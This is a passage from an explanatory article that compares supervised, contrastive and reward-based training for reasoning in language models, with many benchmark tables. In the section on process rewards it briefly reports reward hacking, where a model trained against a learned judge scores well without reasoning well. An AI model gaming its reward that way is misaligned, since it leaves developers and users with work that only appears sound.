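| DPO with SFT term, one round | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |
| DPO with SFT term, last round | 81.6 | 86.7 | 20.8 |

The fair comparison is between SFT and a single round of the combined loss, since both used the same preferred traces. Adding contrast raised accuracy by eight points on GSM8K and five on the ARC science questions, but by less than one on MATH. Pang and colleagues did not run the SFT baseline for further rounds, so some of the later improvement may come from repetition. Fresh samples clearly mattered, since doubling the number of pairs in one round gave 74.8% on GSM8K, while a second round gave 78.0%.

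Failures also become rarer as the model improves. On ARC, the number of usable pairs fell from about 20,000 in the first round to 5,000 in the third, because the model no longer got many of the questions wrong. ARC is multiple-choice, so some of the preferred traces must have reached the right answer by luck. Pang and colleagues consider the method robust to this noise because the model's answers still became more accurate, but they did not measure whether the reasoning in the traces became sounder.

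### Comparing single steps

A long wrong solution often starts well. DPO lowers the probability of the whole text, good steps included. Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, compared only the step where the solution first goes wrong. They built each training example in three stages:

1. The model solves a question in numbered steps, and a program keeps the solutions with wrong answers.
2. A person or GPT-4 finds the first wrong step, which becomes the rejected step.
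3. The model continues several times from the correct steps before it. The first step of a continuation that reaches the right answer becomes the preferred step.

The loss is the DPO loss applied to single steps instead of whole traces, and conditioned on the question plus the shared correct steps instead of the question alone. For Trace C, the rejected step is "12 × 4 = 48" and the preferred step might be "12 ÷ 3 = 4".

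With 5,000 training examples each, DPO raised a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model from 61.7% to 62.5% on MATH, and Step-DPO raised it to 64.1%. DPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 54.8% to 55.0%, and Step-DPO raised it to 55.8%. The test has 5,000 problems, so a score near 55% has a sampling error of about 0.7 points, and the smaller model's improvement is weak evidence. Step-DPO raised the smaller model to only 55.1% when GPT-4, rather than the model itself, wrote the corrected steps.

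Trace B can't supply a rejected step here either, because the first stage collects only traces with wrong answers. In the third stage, though, it could supply a wrong step as the preferred one. To guard against this, Lai and colleagues had people or GPT-4 remove such steps.

*RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues, 2024) explains why the location of the error matters. It defines the value of a partial solution as the probability that the model will reach the right answer from there, and the advantage of a step as the change in value it brings. Suppose the model solves the pens question 60% of the time. If it succeeds 95% of the time after "12 ÷ 3 = 4", that step has an advantage of 0.35. If it succeeds 5% of the time after "12 × 4 = 48", the advantage is −0.55. A later step like "The answer is £48" then has an advantage close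 to zero, because the model was already unlikely to reach the right answer.

They proved that DPO on suitably sampled pairs of steps has the same optimum as a form of reward-based training that weights each step in proportion to exp(advantage/β). *GPO* (2025) contains a similar theorem. Training on ordinary pairs of whole traces induces the wrong advantages, because it credits every step of a trace that reaches the right answer and penalizes every step of one that doesn't.

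"RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning by Eight ..." continued wrong solutions from successive steps to find the first step from which the model would usually fail, and cut the rejected trace off there. This per-step training lowered DeepSeek-Math-7B's error on GSM8K and MATH about as much as SFT on eight times as much synthetic data would have. Training on the model's own right-answer traces helped only as much as doubling the data. On MATH, training on ordinary DPO pairs did no better than SFT.

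Setlur and colleagues also tested lucky traces by inserting steps that usually lead to failure into traces that still ended with the right answer. A model trained on these by SFT performed worse than the model that had written them. Per-step DPO then improved the trained model's accuracy by more than six points. So contrastive training can undo bad habits that a model learns from traces selected only for their final answers.

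Per-step DPO works only if the bad step usually leads to failure. The step "12 + 4 = 16" is bad, but it leads to the right price for 12 pens nearly every time, so it has a high advantage. The starting model also matters. In a toy task of finding a path through a star-shaped graph, per-step DPO rapidly reduced the test error of models that had received little SFT, but did nothing for one that SFT had overtrained. The overtrained model succeeded by relying on a feature it had memorized, so the memorized step looked valuable in its samples.

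Later work mostly changed how developers label the steps. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) trains on every step, with rewards from a process reward model (a model trained to score steps). The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes other methods that use tree search or a stronger language model as the judge. Labels based on continuations have the same weakness when applied to Trace B. For example, in a Step-DPO baseline built for *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), a step counts as correct if it is consistent with the right final answer across at least eight sampled continuations. A judge that reads the steps might catch B, but its own mistakes then enter the data.

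### DAIL: contrast against shortcuts

Two methods from 2026 use contrast for a narrower purpose, which is to correct a specific fault of training on likelihood alone.

*Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (Mendes, Park and Ritter, 2026) describes a way to train models on experts' solutions to problems the models can't solve. These solutions skip steps that a human reader would fill in, and direct SFT on them made the model worse. Mendes and colleagues therefore had the model first rewrite each solution, filling in the missing steps while looking at the original. This has the same problem as STaR's hints, because a model that can see the result may jump to it without deriving it.

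Their loss, part of a method called DAIL (Distribution Aligned Imitation Learning), uses the same model in three roles. The student sees only the question. The teacher is a frozen copy that also sees the expert's full solution. The negative reference is a frozen copy that sees the final answer, if there is one, and a bare list of intermediate results, so it tends to leap from one result to the next. For each token of the rewritten trace, the loss is

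KL(student ‖ teacher) − γ KL(student ‖ negative reference)

where each KL divergence compares two distributions over the next token. Mendes and colleagues set γ to 0.1, so training pulls the student towards the teacher and pushes it, much more weakly, away from the negative reference. Unlike DPO, the method needs no rejected trace. The contrast is between two predictions about the same text.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 417 competition problems that it had failed in all 32 attempts. For comparison, they used the same problems with GRPO, a reward-based method that scores each trace against others sampled for the same question. The table gives pass@1 and pass@128 on three competition mathematics tests.

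| Training | IMO-AnswerBench | BeyondAIME | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8 / 33.5 | 4.1 / 41.0 | 9.8 / 51.7 |
| GRPO | 7.7 / 32.8 | 4.2 / 40.0 | 9.0 / 53.3 |
| DAIL | 6.4 / 37.8 | 4.3 / 46.0 | 8.8 / 63.3 |

DAIL hardly changed how often a single attempt succeeded, but it increased the number of problems the model could solve at least once. On BeyondAIME, which has 100 problems, training towards the teacher alone raised pass@128 from 41 to 44, and also training away from the negative reference raised it to 46. Across the three tests combined, the contrastive loss beat plain likelihood on both measures. Its pass@1 advantage was larger when the teacher had written the traces by itself, probably because those traces contained more shortcuts.

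Mendes and colleagues attribute the gain to the penalty on shortcuts. Their main evidence is that models trained on likelihood scored highest on the 417 training problems but worse than DAIL on new ones. Learned shortcuts would produce that pattern, but so would ordinary overfitting. Counting the shortcuts in the trained models' traces would test the explanation more directly.

The method also works when no program can check the answer. After training on 669 olympiad proofs, Qwen3 models matched their earlier pass@128 with roughly half as many tokens. A weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, solved 24% of BeyondAIME in 128 tries both before and after training on the 417 problems.

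### A margin loss for inverse reasoning models

*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (Korman, 2026) addresses the common case in which developers have questions and answers but no traces. Korman trained a second model, called an inverse model, to take a question and its answer and write a trace that could connect them.

Korman first used SFT on the original model's successful traces to train a model that writes a trace when given a question and an answer. The trained model tended to ignore the answer, and some of its traces led to a different one. Korman thinks this is probably because a trace has far more tokens than an answer, and the model can predict most of the trace's tokens from the question and the preceding text, so maximizing likelihood does little to train it to use the answer.

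The remedy was a margin loss. For each question, the original model writes a group of traces that includes both successes and failures. Let ℓ<sub>+</sub> be the average log-probability per token that the inverse model gives to the successful traces, and ℓ<sub>−</sub> the same average for the failed ones. Then

L<sub>cont</sub> = max(m − (ℓ<sub>+</sub> − ℓ<sub>−</sub>), 0)

and the total loss is the SFT loss plus λL<sub>cont</sub>, with m and λ both set to 1. If the typical token has a probability of 0.8 in successful traces and 0.5 in failed ones, the gap is 0.47 and the margin loss is 0.53. Once the gap reaches 1, meaning that tokens of successful traces are about 2.7 times as probable, the loss is zero and the push stops. The DPO loss never reaches zero, though its push fades. The margin loss also needs no reference model.

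The original model then trains by plain SFT on the inverse model's traces. Korman tested this with Qwen3-0.6B on the number puzzle Countdown, after GRPO had stopped improving it. On a fresh set of puzzles, the model failed all 32 attempts on 17% of them. Rejection sampling gives no training traces for those puzzles, but the inverse model wrote usable traces for 30% of them.

Training mostly on inverse traces raised pass@1 from 8% to 19% on hard Countdown puzzles, which the model had solved at most a quarter of the time. Rejection sampling reached 13%, and further GRPO reached 23%. On pass@32, training mostly on inverse traces scored highest at 87%, followed by GRPO at 79% and rejection sampling at 75%. Gains were much smaller on GSM8K, where training only on inverse traces lowered overall pass@1 from 82% to 76%. A Countdown answer is a complete arithmetic expression that reveals most of the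 solution, while a GSM8K answer is a single number.

Korman gives no results for an inverse model trained without the margin loss, so we don't know how much that loss contributes. The check on the traces is also lenient, because it keeps any trace that the original model answers correctly when given it. As Korman notes, a trace that merely repeated the answer would pass.

### Failures without pairs

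Negative-aware fine-tuning (NFT) includes failed responses in a likelihood loss without pairing them with successful ones. Yu and colleagues describe it as building an "implicit negative policy" from right and wrong responses together. This is possible because a model's attempts are a mixture of successes and failures, so the full distribution, the success rate and the distribution of successes together determine the distribution of failures.

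Suppose half of the model's attempts at the pens question succeed, and 10% of all its attempts are Trace C. The policy in training should describe only successes. If it gives C a probability of 10%, the implied probability of C among failures is also 10%. If it gives C a probability of 0%, the implied probability among failures is 20%. Raising C's probability among failures therefore lowers it in the policy that developers will use.

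*NFT* (2025) compares the method with several others on six mathematics tests. DAPO in the table is a reward-based method developed from GRPO.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average (%) | Qwen2.5-32B, average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6 | 29.6 |
| Rejection sampling | 48.3 | 52.8 |
| DPO | 48.9 | not given |
| GRPO | 49.5 | not given |
| DAPO | 51.2 | 59.9 |
| NFT | 51.7 | 59.2 |

Using the failures improved on rejection sampling by 3.4 points for the smaller model and 6.4 for the larger, nearly closing the gap to the best reward-based result. The benefit was uneven, since rejection sampling gave the smaller model its best score on AIME 2024. DPO also uses failures but beat rejection sampling by only 0.6 points, so how a method uses bad traces evidently matters as much as whether it has them. NFT's labels also come from final answers, so it treats Trace B as a success.

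### A preference stage in the training sequence

Developers often put contrastive training between SFT and reward-based training. A gain after this stage, like the one Olmo 3's developers reported, may not come from the contrast, because the stage also adds training text and computation. The right baseline is a copy of the model that gets more SFT on only the preferred traces, as in Pang and colleagues' comparison.

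Contrastive training can follow either SFT or reinforcement learning. Lai and colleagues applied Step-DPO to six models straight after SFT, and the models' MATH scores rose by 1.0 to 3.0 points, with the largest gains in the largest models. They also applied it to DeepSeekMath-RL, a 7-billion-parameter model already trained with reinforcement learning, and its score rose from 51.7% to 53.2%.

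## The case for training by reward

Reward-based training needs only questions and a way to score the model's attempts, while supervised and contrastive training need traces that somebody has written or sorted. Supporters of reward-based training argue that the model practises on its own mistakes, that nobody has to write solutions, and that the model can find methods no teacher showed it. How far these arguments hold depends largely on the scoring method.

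### Outcome and process rewards

For *DeepSeek-R1*, a program determined the outcome reward by comparing the model's answers to mathematics problems with the known results and running its code against test cases. A second, equally weighted reward went to responses that put the reasoning between the required tags. Neither reward depended on whether the reasoning steps were sound.

A process reward is harder to supply, because programs can rarely check a step written in ordinary language. The scores usually come from a process reward model trained on labelled steps. The model being trained then gets feedback at many points in the trace, but the accuracy of that feedback is limited by the quality of the labels.

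### One GRPO update

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It simplifies an older algorithm, PPO, which trains a second model of similar size to predict the reward from each point in a trace. GRPO compares traces with each other instead:

1. The model writes a group of traces for one question. DeepSeekMath's developers used 64 per question.
2. A rule or a reward model gives each trace a reward, r<sub>i</sub>.
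3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation. The result is the trace's advantage, A<sub>i</sub>.
4. The update changes the log-probability of every token in the trace in proportion to A<sub>i</sub>.

Suppose the model answers the pens question with Traces A, B and C, which receive rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The mean reward is 0.67 and the standard deviation is 0.47, so the advantages are +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41. The update makes every token of A and B more probable and every token of C less probable. Trace B adds pens to pounds, but each of its tokens gets the same advantage as those of the sound solution, Trace A.

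Two safeguards limit the change. Let ρ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the trace. The quantity that training maximizes for each token is

min(ρA<sub>i</sub>, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A<sub>i</sub>)

where "clip" holds ρ within the given range. If ε is 0.2, a token in Trace A gains nothing further once it is 20% more probable than it was at sampling. A KL penalty, like the one in the objective behind DPO, also keeps the model near a reference model.

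If all the traces in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Under GRPO with an outcome reward, the model therefore learns only from questions it gets right some of the time.

### What a process reward changes

DeepSeekMath's process version of the algorithm normalizes all the step scores in the group together. Each token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores for its own step and all later ones. Suppose a perfect judge gives 1 to a sound step and 0 to an unsound one, and the closing sentence counts as part of the last step. Trace A's two steps score 1 each, and the single steps in B and C score 0. Normalization turns these scores into +1, +1, −1 and −1. The tokens in A's first step get +2 and those in its second get +1. The tokens in B and C get −1, so trace B now becomes less probable.

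An imperfect judge may not catch B. DeepSeekMath labelled steps by sampling continuations. Like per-step DPO, this method would probably favour "12 + 4 = 16". If that step scored 1, B's advantage would be +0.58.

Adding up step scores can also reward padding. If Trace A had a correct but useless third step, such as "12 ÷ 1 = 12", the advantage of its first step would rise from 2 to 2.45. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) warns that process feedback can lead to needlessly long traces and unstable training unless developers add an overall constraint. In DeepSeekMath's experiments with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, process rewards still outperformed outcome rewards.

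### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

R1-Zero is the best-known evidence for reward-based training. DeepSeek's researchers skipped SFT because they suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit the model's exploration. They argue that written solutions often leave out the checking and reconsidering that a solver needs.

DeepSeek's researchers trained DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, by reward for 10,400 steps, with 16 traces for each of 32 questions per step. Pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and taking the most common of several answers raised accuracy to 86.7%. The traces became much longer, and the model increasingly checked its work and tried alternatives. Accuracy and trace length both jumped at step 8,200, when the researchers doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens.

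The same base model scored 59.0% after SFT on a few thousand curated traces, and 74.0% after further training by reward. R1-Zero, trained by reward alone, did better than this SFT run, but it trained on over five million of its own traces. The SFT model was far better at following instructions, scoring 71.7% on a standard test compared with R1-Zero's 46.6%. R1-Zero's traces were also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, which its rewards did not discourage.

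It is less clear that the model discovered its methods by itself, because its pretraining data included web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. As a check, the researchers trained Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before the first reasoning models and so could not have learned from their traces. It reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the standard instruction-tuned version, so the gain did not depend on traces from a reasoning model.

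However, it probably did need a well-prepared base model. DeepSeek's early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters produced repetitive traces and no meaningful gain on AIME. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), describes studies in which base models that already checked their work and backtracked gained more from reinforcement learning. Other studies it covers found internal representations of backtracking in base models. These results suggest that rewards work at least partly by strengthening behaviors the model already has.

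A more recent comparison used the same amount of compute for both methods. In *Pixel is All You Need*, Chu, Shi and colleagues (2026) built small models that read questions and write their steps as images. On word problems, GRPO raised the accuracy of a 130-million-parameter model from 23.7% to 84.6%, while SFT reached at most 39.0%. But a model of the same size reached 78.6% in their scaling tests, apparently through supervised training alone, so SFT can exceed 39.0%.

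### The first comparison of trace errors

None of these results show whether the steps were correct. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) made the first direct comparison that measured step correctness, using GSM8K and a 70-billion-parameter model. Some versions of the model learned from human solutions through SFT. Others started from a prompt with five worked examples and then used only final answers. The second approach needed one to four tokens of labels per question, compared with hundreds for SFT.

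For each test question, the model generated 96 solutions, and the researchers chose one by majority vote or with a reward model. People then read 200 solutions with correct final answers from each version. The trace error rate is the share of these solutions with at least one wrong step.

| Training | How they chose the solution | Final-answer error (%) | Trace error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
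| Final-answer reward | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| SFT, then final-answer reward | Majority vote | 20.2 | 12.1 |
| SFT | Outcome reward model | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| SFT | Process reward model | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| Final-answer reward | Outcome reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Reward from outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8 | 5.5 |
| SFT, then reward from outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7 | 3.4 |
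| SFT, then reward from process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9 | 3.8 |

With majority voting, SFT and the final-answer reward gave nearly the same number of right answers, but the reward-trained model's traces had more errors. For example, one of its solutions stated that there are "2 days in a day" but still reached the right answer. Across all questions, about 69% of the SFT model's solutions had both a right answer and sound steps, compared with 61% of the reward-trained model's.

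The trace error rates are rough because the raters often disagreed. The rates were 4.8% for SFT and 7.9% for the final-answer reward when both raters had to report an error, and 18.0% and 31.7% when one was enough.

Uesato and colleagues trained an outcome reward model only to predict whether a solution would reach the right answer. Its predictions agreed with human judgments of the steps 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognizing a sound step is easier than working out the answer. This would explain why using this model instead of a plain answer check during training cut trace error from 12.4% to 5.5%. They caution that the effect may depend on the subject, since wrong steps in these problems rarely lead to right answers.

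The reinforcement learning in this study also differed from GRPO. The model wrote traces, a filter or reward model selected some, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on those. With the final-answer reward, this amounts to repeated rounds of rejection sampling, with no penalty for failed traces.

### Choosing solutions by their steps

Uesato and colleagues found little difference between outcome and process reward models on GSM8K. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with harder problems and a stronger model. They used the reward models only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

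People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, and the training used each solution's labels only up to the first mistake. The process reward model scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. The solutions it chose were right on 78.2% of 500 problems from the MATH test. On 234 newer exam questions, its choices were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting.

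The two reward models had different training data, so the researchers also ran a smaller, controlled experiment. They used the large process reward model to label the same solutions in different ways. Step labels worked best, followed by the model's labels for whole solutions, then labels based only on the final answer. The difference between the last two probably comes from lucky traces, because only the answer check is certain to label Trace B as correct.

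These scores still count only final answers, so they don't show how often the chosen solutions were sound. *DeepSeekMath* also estimates that about 20% of the step labels were wrong.

### Process rewards in 2026

The best-known reasoning models were trained without process rewards, even though these two studies had made such rewards look like the natural next step. DeepSeek-R1, whose rewards for reasoning came from rules, solved 97.3% of the 500 MATH problems with a single attempt each. Its developers had tried process reward models and dropped them. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step was correct. They also reported that a learned judge led to reward hacking, in which the model finds ways to score well without reasoning well. They still considered process reward models useful for ranking finished solutions.

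The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly warns that a model rewarded for plausible steps may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. Much current research therefore concerns where the scores come from. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains a judge on step labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned judge with programmed checks.

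Others try to use fewer step labels. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model to track whether a solution is still valid after each step, so that final-answer labels can also help it judge earlier steps. This model improved results over an existing process reward model by 5.6% on average when it guided a search and by 2.1% when it supplied rewards for training. *GRPO-VPS* (2026) derives its step scores from changes in the model's beliefs, and reports higher accuracy and shorter traces than ordinary GRPO. If those beliefs are about the final answer, though, Trace B might score well under this method too.

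Process rewards are still used, but outcome rewards remain simpler when a program can check the answer. Rewarding the quality of the trace itself raises further problems.

### A theorem about backtracking

*Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (Wei and Kim, 2026) formalizes the argument about learning from mistakes by treating reasoning as a search through a graph. W branches lead away from a fork, and one of them ends at the target. Each branch runs through K "diamonds", pairs of points joined by L parallel edges. The model chooses each move based only on its previous move. Before post-training, it picks at random from the available moves.

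The SFT data contain only shortest paths, which never go backwards, so training leaves the probabilities of continuing backwards unchanged. The reward-based model earns 1 for reaching the target, minus a penalty for every move. It often enters dead ends, where wandering lowers its reward, so training eventually makes it more likely to leave quickly. Wei and Kim prove that this model learns to follow a branch to its end and then go straight back to the fork. Its search takes on the order of WK moves, while the SFT model's takes about WL<sup>K</sup> when L is large.

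In the experiment, W and K were 15 and L was 5, and the reward-trained model needed 900 moves on average. An SFT model leaving a dead end would get past a diamond without turning round only 14% of the time (5/6 × 1/6). If it turns round, it goes all the way back to the dead end, because SFT has taught it always to continue forwards. Its chance of getting past all 15 diamonds in one attempt is about 1 in 7 trillion. The untrained model needs about 50,000 moves by the standard formula for random walks, so in this setting training on perfect solutions is far worse than no training.

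The result depends heavily on what the SFT data contain. It applies to SFT on tidy solutions, but many current SFT sets include backtracking, such as the R1 traces that DeepSeek used for its distilled models. Wei and Kim also prove that SFT on the reward-trained model's own traces gives the same order of search time as reward-based training. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that training on tidy solutions lowered accuracy, while training on long traces with dead ends raised it. Hu and colleagues likewise cite evidence that harder problems need SFT data with more backtracking. Reward-based training is one way to obtain such traces.

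The model's lack of memory also exaggerates the gap. If a separate program stops the model from repeating a move in the same direction, the SFT model needs on the order of WKL moves, so its disadvantage shrinks to a factor of about L. A real language model can read its earlier steps and may avoid some repetition without such a program.

Wei and Kim's model also does not use its target, so neither kind of training can teach it to pick the right branch. On real problems, a good trace may teach a model to choose a better approach at the start, reducing the need to backtrack.

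### When the final answer gives no guidance

An outcome reward can also fail completely. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (Lyu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies a task in which the input is a row of numbers, each +1 or −1, and only some positions affect the answer. In the parity version, the answer is the product of the numbers at those positions. The model can multiply these numbers in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on. With eight relevant positions, this takes three steps.

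If the model picks even one wrong position, its final answer is right half the time, so a nearly correct method gets no more reward than guessing. Lyu and colleagues prove that, with only a final-answer reward, the useful signal in the gradient shrinks exponentially as the input gets longer. With a reward for every step, their one-layer transformer can learn the whole chain in a single update.

Ordinary SFT can also learn all the steps at once, because the model predicts each step from correct earlier ones. In a variant of SFT, the model continues from its own earlier steps while the loss compares its output with a fixed correct trace. This variant learns only one step per update, because the later labels don't help until the earlier steps are right.

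The process reward in this proof scores each step against what the model wrote just before it. It would count the last sentence of Trace C, "The answer is £48", as correct because it follows from the 48 above it. When Lyu and colleagues instead compared each step with a fixed correct solution, reinforcement learning could also proceed step by step. They conclude that how fast a model learns depends on whether each step gets useful feedback, not simply on whether the method is SFT or reinforcement learning.

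Their transformer is much simpler than a language model, and its design fixes which earlier results each step can use, but the contrast between parity and the graph task is still informative. A random walk through the graph eventually reaches the target, and each wasted move lowers the reward a little, so the outcome reward can guide the model from the start. A problem that a language model fails on every attempt is more like parity. All the traces earn the same reward, so GRPO makes no update, and the model needs a good example or credit for partial progress.

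## Does supervised training generalize and add ability?

Training on good examples can teach a model to solve a problem that it would never have solved by itself, but researchers disagree about whether this training generalizes to tasks that the examples did not cover. They also disagree about whether it adds ability by letting the model solve new problems, or only raises the odds of solutions the model could already have written.

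### Changing the rules of a card game

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared how well supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning generalize, using Llama-3.2-Vision-11B and two tasks whose rules could be changed. In GeneralPoints, the model gets four playing cards and must combine their numbers into an equation that equals 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt included the new rule. In V-IRL, the model follows written directions through city streets. It was trained on compass directions such as "northeast" and tested on relative ones such as "slightly left". Both tasks have a text version and an image version. For the image versions, the researchers also tested the model with cards of a different color or in a different city.

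All runs started from a model that had already been trained with some SFT. One copy then got more SFT on correct answers, and another got reinforcement learning with the same amount of compute. During reinforcement learning, a program checked each attempt and returned a message, and the model could try again.

| What changed after training | Before (%) | After reward-based training (%) | After more SFT (%) |
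|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Card values, images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Type of direction, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Type of direction, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Card color | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| City | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

SFT made the model worse in all six tests. The score of 1.3% is the share of single moves that were correct. Random moves would score around 10%, so the model was not guessing. It was probably still using the rule from training. Chu and colleagues found that a model given far too much SFT did keep using its training rule, and reinforcement learning could not repair it. The SFT loss allows this kind of failure because every training prompt contained the same rule, so the model could reach a low loss without using that part of the prompt.

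These results are weak evidence about SFT on reasoning traces, because the training texts contained no reasoning. In the card game, each target was a short record of the cards, their numbers and the finished equation. The advantage of reward-based training also depended on retries. With up to ten checked attempts per problem, the score on the new card values rose by 6.0 points, but with a single attempt it rose by only 0.5. Chu and colleagues also tried SFT on records that included mistakes and the checker's messages, and the model still got worse on the new rule. They concluded that SFT itself, not the data, was the problem, although these records came from the same single rule.

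Reward-based training also needed SFT first. Without it, every run failed, because the base model's rambling answers gave the checker nothing to score.

### From mathematics to other subjects

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) studied the question in realistic training, first comparing more than 20 open reasoning models. Those trained by reward usually kept or improved their scores outside mathematics, while those trained by SFT often got worse at tasks that need little reasoning.

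These models differed in many other ways, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics questions. For SFT, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the traces, and a filter kept only those with correct answers. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO and rewarded correct answers.

| Test | Base model (%) | SFT on traces (%) | GRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
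| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

SFT did transfer to science and planning, so even here the claim that it "memorizes" is too strong. It did the most damage on tasks that the model should simply answer. When the researchers asked for a resignation email, the SFT model's response was full of words like "Hmm", "Wait" and "Alternatively", a habit it had picked up from learning to write long mathematical traces.

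Huan and colleagues summarize transfer with an index that divides a model's average relative gain on other tasks by its average relative gain in mathematics. The separate test scores are better evidence, because the index is unreliable when the gain in mathematics is small. A second SFT model, trained on short solutions without a thinking phase, improved little in mathematics and scored 741.5 for transfer to other reasoning tasks, against 79.6 for GRPO. Nearly all of that score came from the planning test, where the base model scored so low that even a small improvement was a large relative gain.

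### The dip and the recovery

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that earlier researchers often stopped training too soon. They used the same base model and teacher as Huan's team, with 20,480 mathematics traces whose answers a program had checked. After one epoch (one pass through the data), they found the familiar pattern of much better mathematics, small gains elsewhere, and a fall on IFEval from 64.2% to 54.3%. Then they trained for eight epochs and tested the model along the way. The table gives averages over three runs.

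| Training step | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) | IFEval (%) | Tokens per GPQA response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.7 | 41.8 | 37.5 | 64.2 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 24.3 | 29.3 | 15.5 | 35.6 | 23,300 |
| 40 | 39.1 | 40.3 | 38.6 | 45.4 | 19,200 |
| 80 (one epoch) | 48.3 | 46.1 | 42.0 | 58.2 | 17,000 |
| 160 | 55.3 | 51.7 | 48.2 | 61.7 | 14,100 |
| 320 | 61.3 | 60.0 | 53.3 | 65.9 | 10,000 |
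| 640 (eight epochs) | 66.0 | 63.4 | 54.5 | 68.4 | 9,000 |

In the paper's main run, the AIME score rose from 14.7% to 66.0% and the GPQA score from 44.1% to 63.3%. (The paper gives the base model's GPQA score as 44.1% in one place and 41.8% in another.) Scores on all four tests in the table ended higher than they started, but three fell sharply first.

A likely reason is that many responses hit the limit of 32,768 tokens before reaching an answer, since after 20 steps the model wrote 23 times as much per science question as before. It had learned to write long responses like the traces before it could make use of the extra length. On one geometry problem, the model at step 40 derived an equation it could not solve, wrote repeatedly that it was stuck, and ran out of tokens. At step 640, it made an arithmetic error on the same problem, found the error by solving the problem a second way, and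 corrected it.

Ren and colleagues found that repeating a small set of traces worked better than training once on a larger set. They compared eight passes through about 2,500 traces with one pass through all 20,480, using the same batch size and number of steps. The repeated small set gave 61.7% on AIME and 59.9% on GPQA, compared with 48.0% and 46.8% for the single pass. If SFT mainly memorized its examples, repeating them should have made transfer worse. Clear overfitting, in which even the mathematics scores fell, appeared only when the researchers doubled both the number of epochs and the learning rate (the size of each update) and never lowered the learning rate.

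This also casts doubt on one of the worst results from Huan's team. HaluEval asks yes-or-no questions, so guessing should get about half of them right, yet their SFT model scored 2.3%. Ren's team trained the same base model on traces from the same teacher, and their model scored 76.0% after one epoch. The 2.3% score is therefore probably due to missing answers or answers the scoring program could not parse, rather than a loss of judgment.

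Longer training reliably restored reasoning in these models, but not always the ability to follow instructions. Granite-4.1-8B, an IBM model, rose from 7.8% to 43.8% on LiveCodeBench, but its IFEval score fell from 55.2% to 42.3% over the full eight epochs. InternLM2.5-20B also ended about four points lower on IFEval.

### What transfers from a toy game

Ren and colleagues also changed the training data while keeping the model and the schedule fixed. One set kept only the final write-up of each mathematics trace and dropped the exploration before it. Another had human-written solutions to the same questions, taken from an existing collection and often missing steps. A third had long traces for the number puzzle Countdown.

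| Training data for Qwen3-14B-Base | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 44.1 | 37.5 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, full traces | 66.0 | 63.3 | 55.1 | 68.9 |
| Mathematics, final write-ups only | 17.0 | 48.3 | 40.3 | 71.7 |
| Mathematics, human solutions | 14.0 | 38.4 | 20.4 | 52.8 |
| Countdown, full traces | 41.7 | 53.0 | 43.8 | 61.3 |

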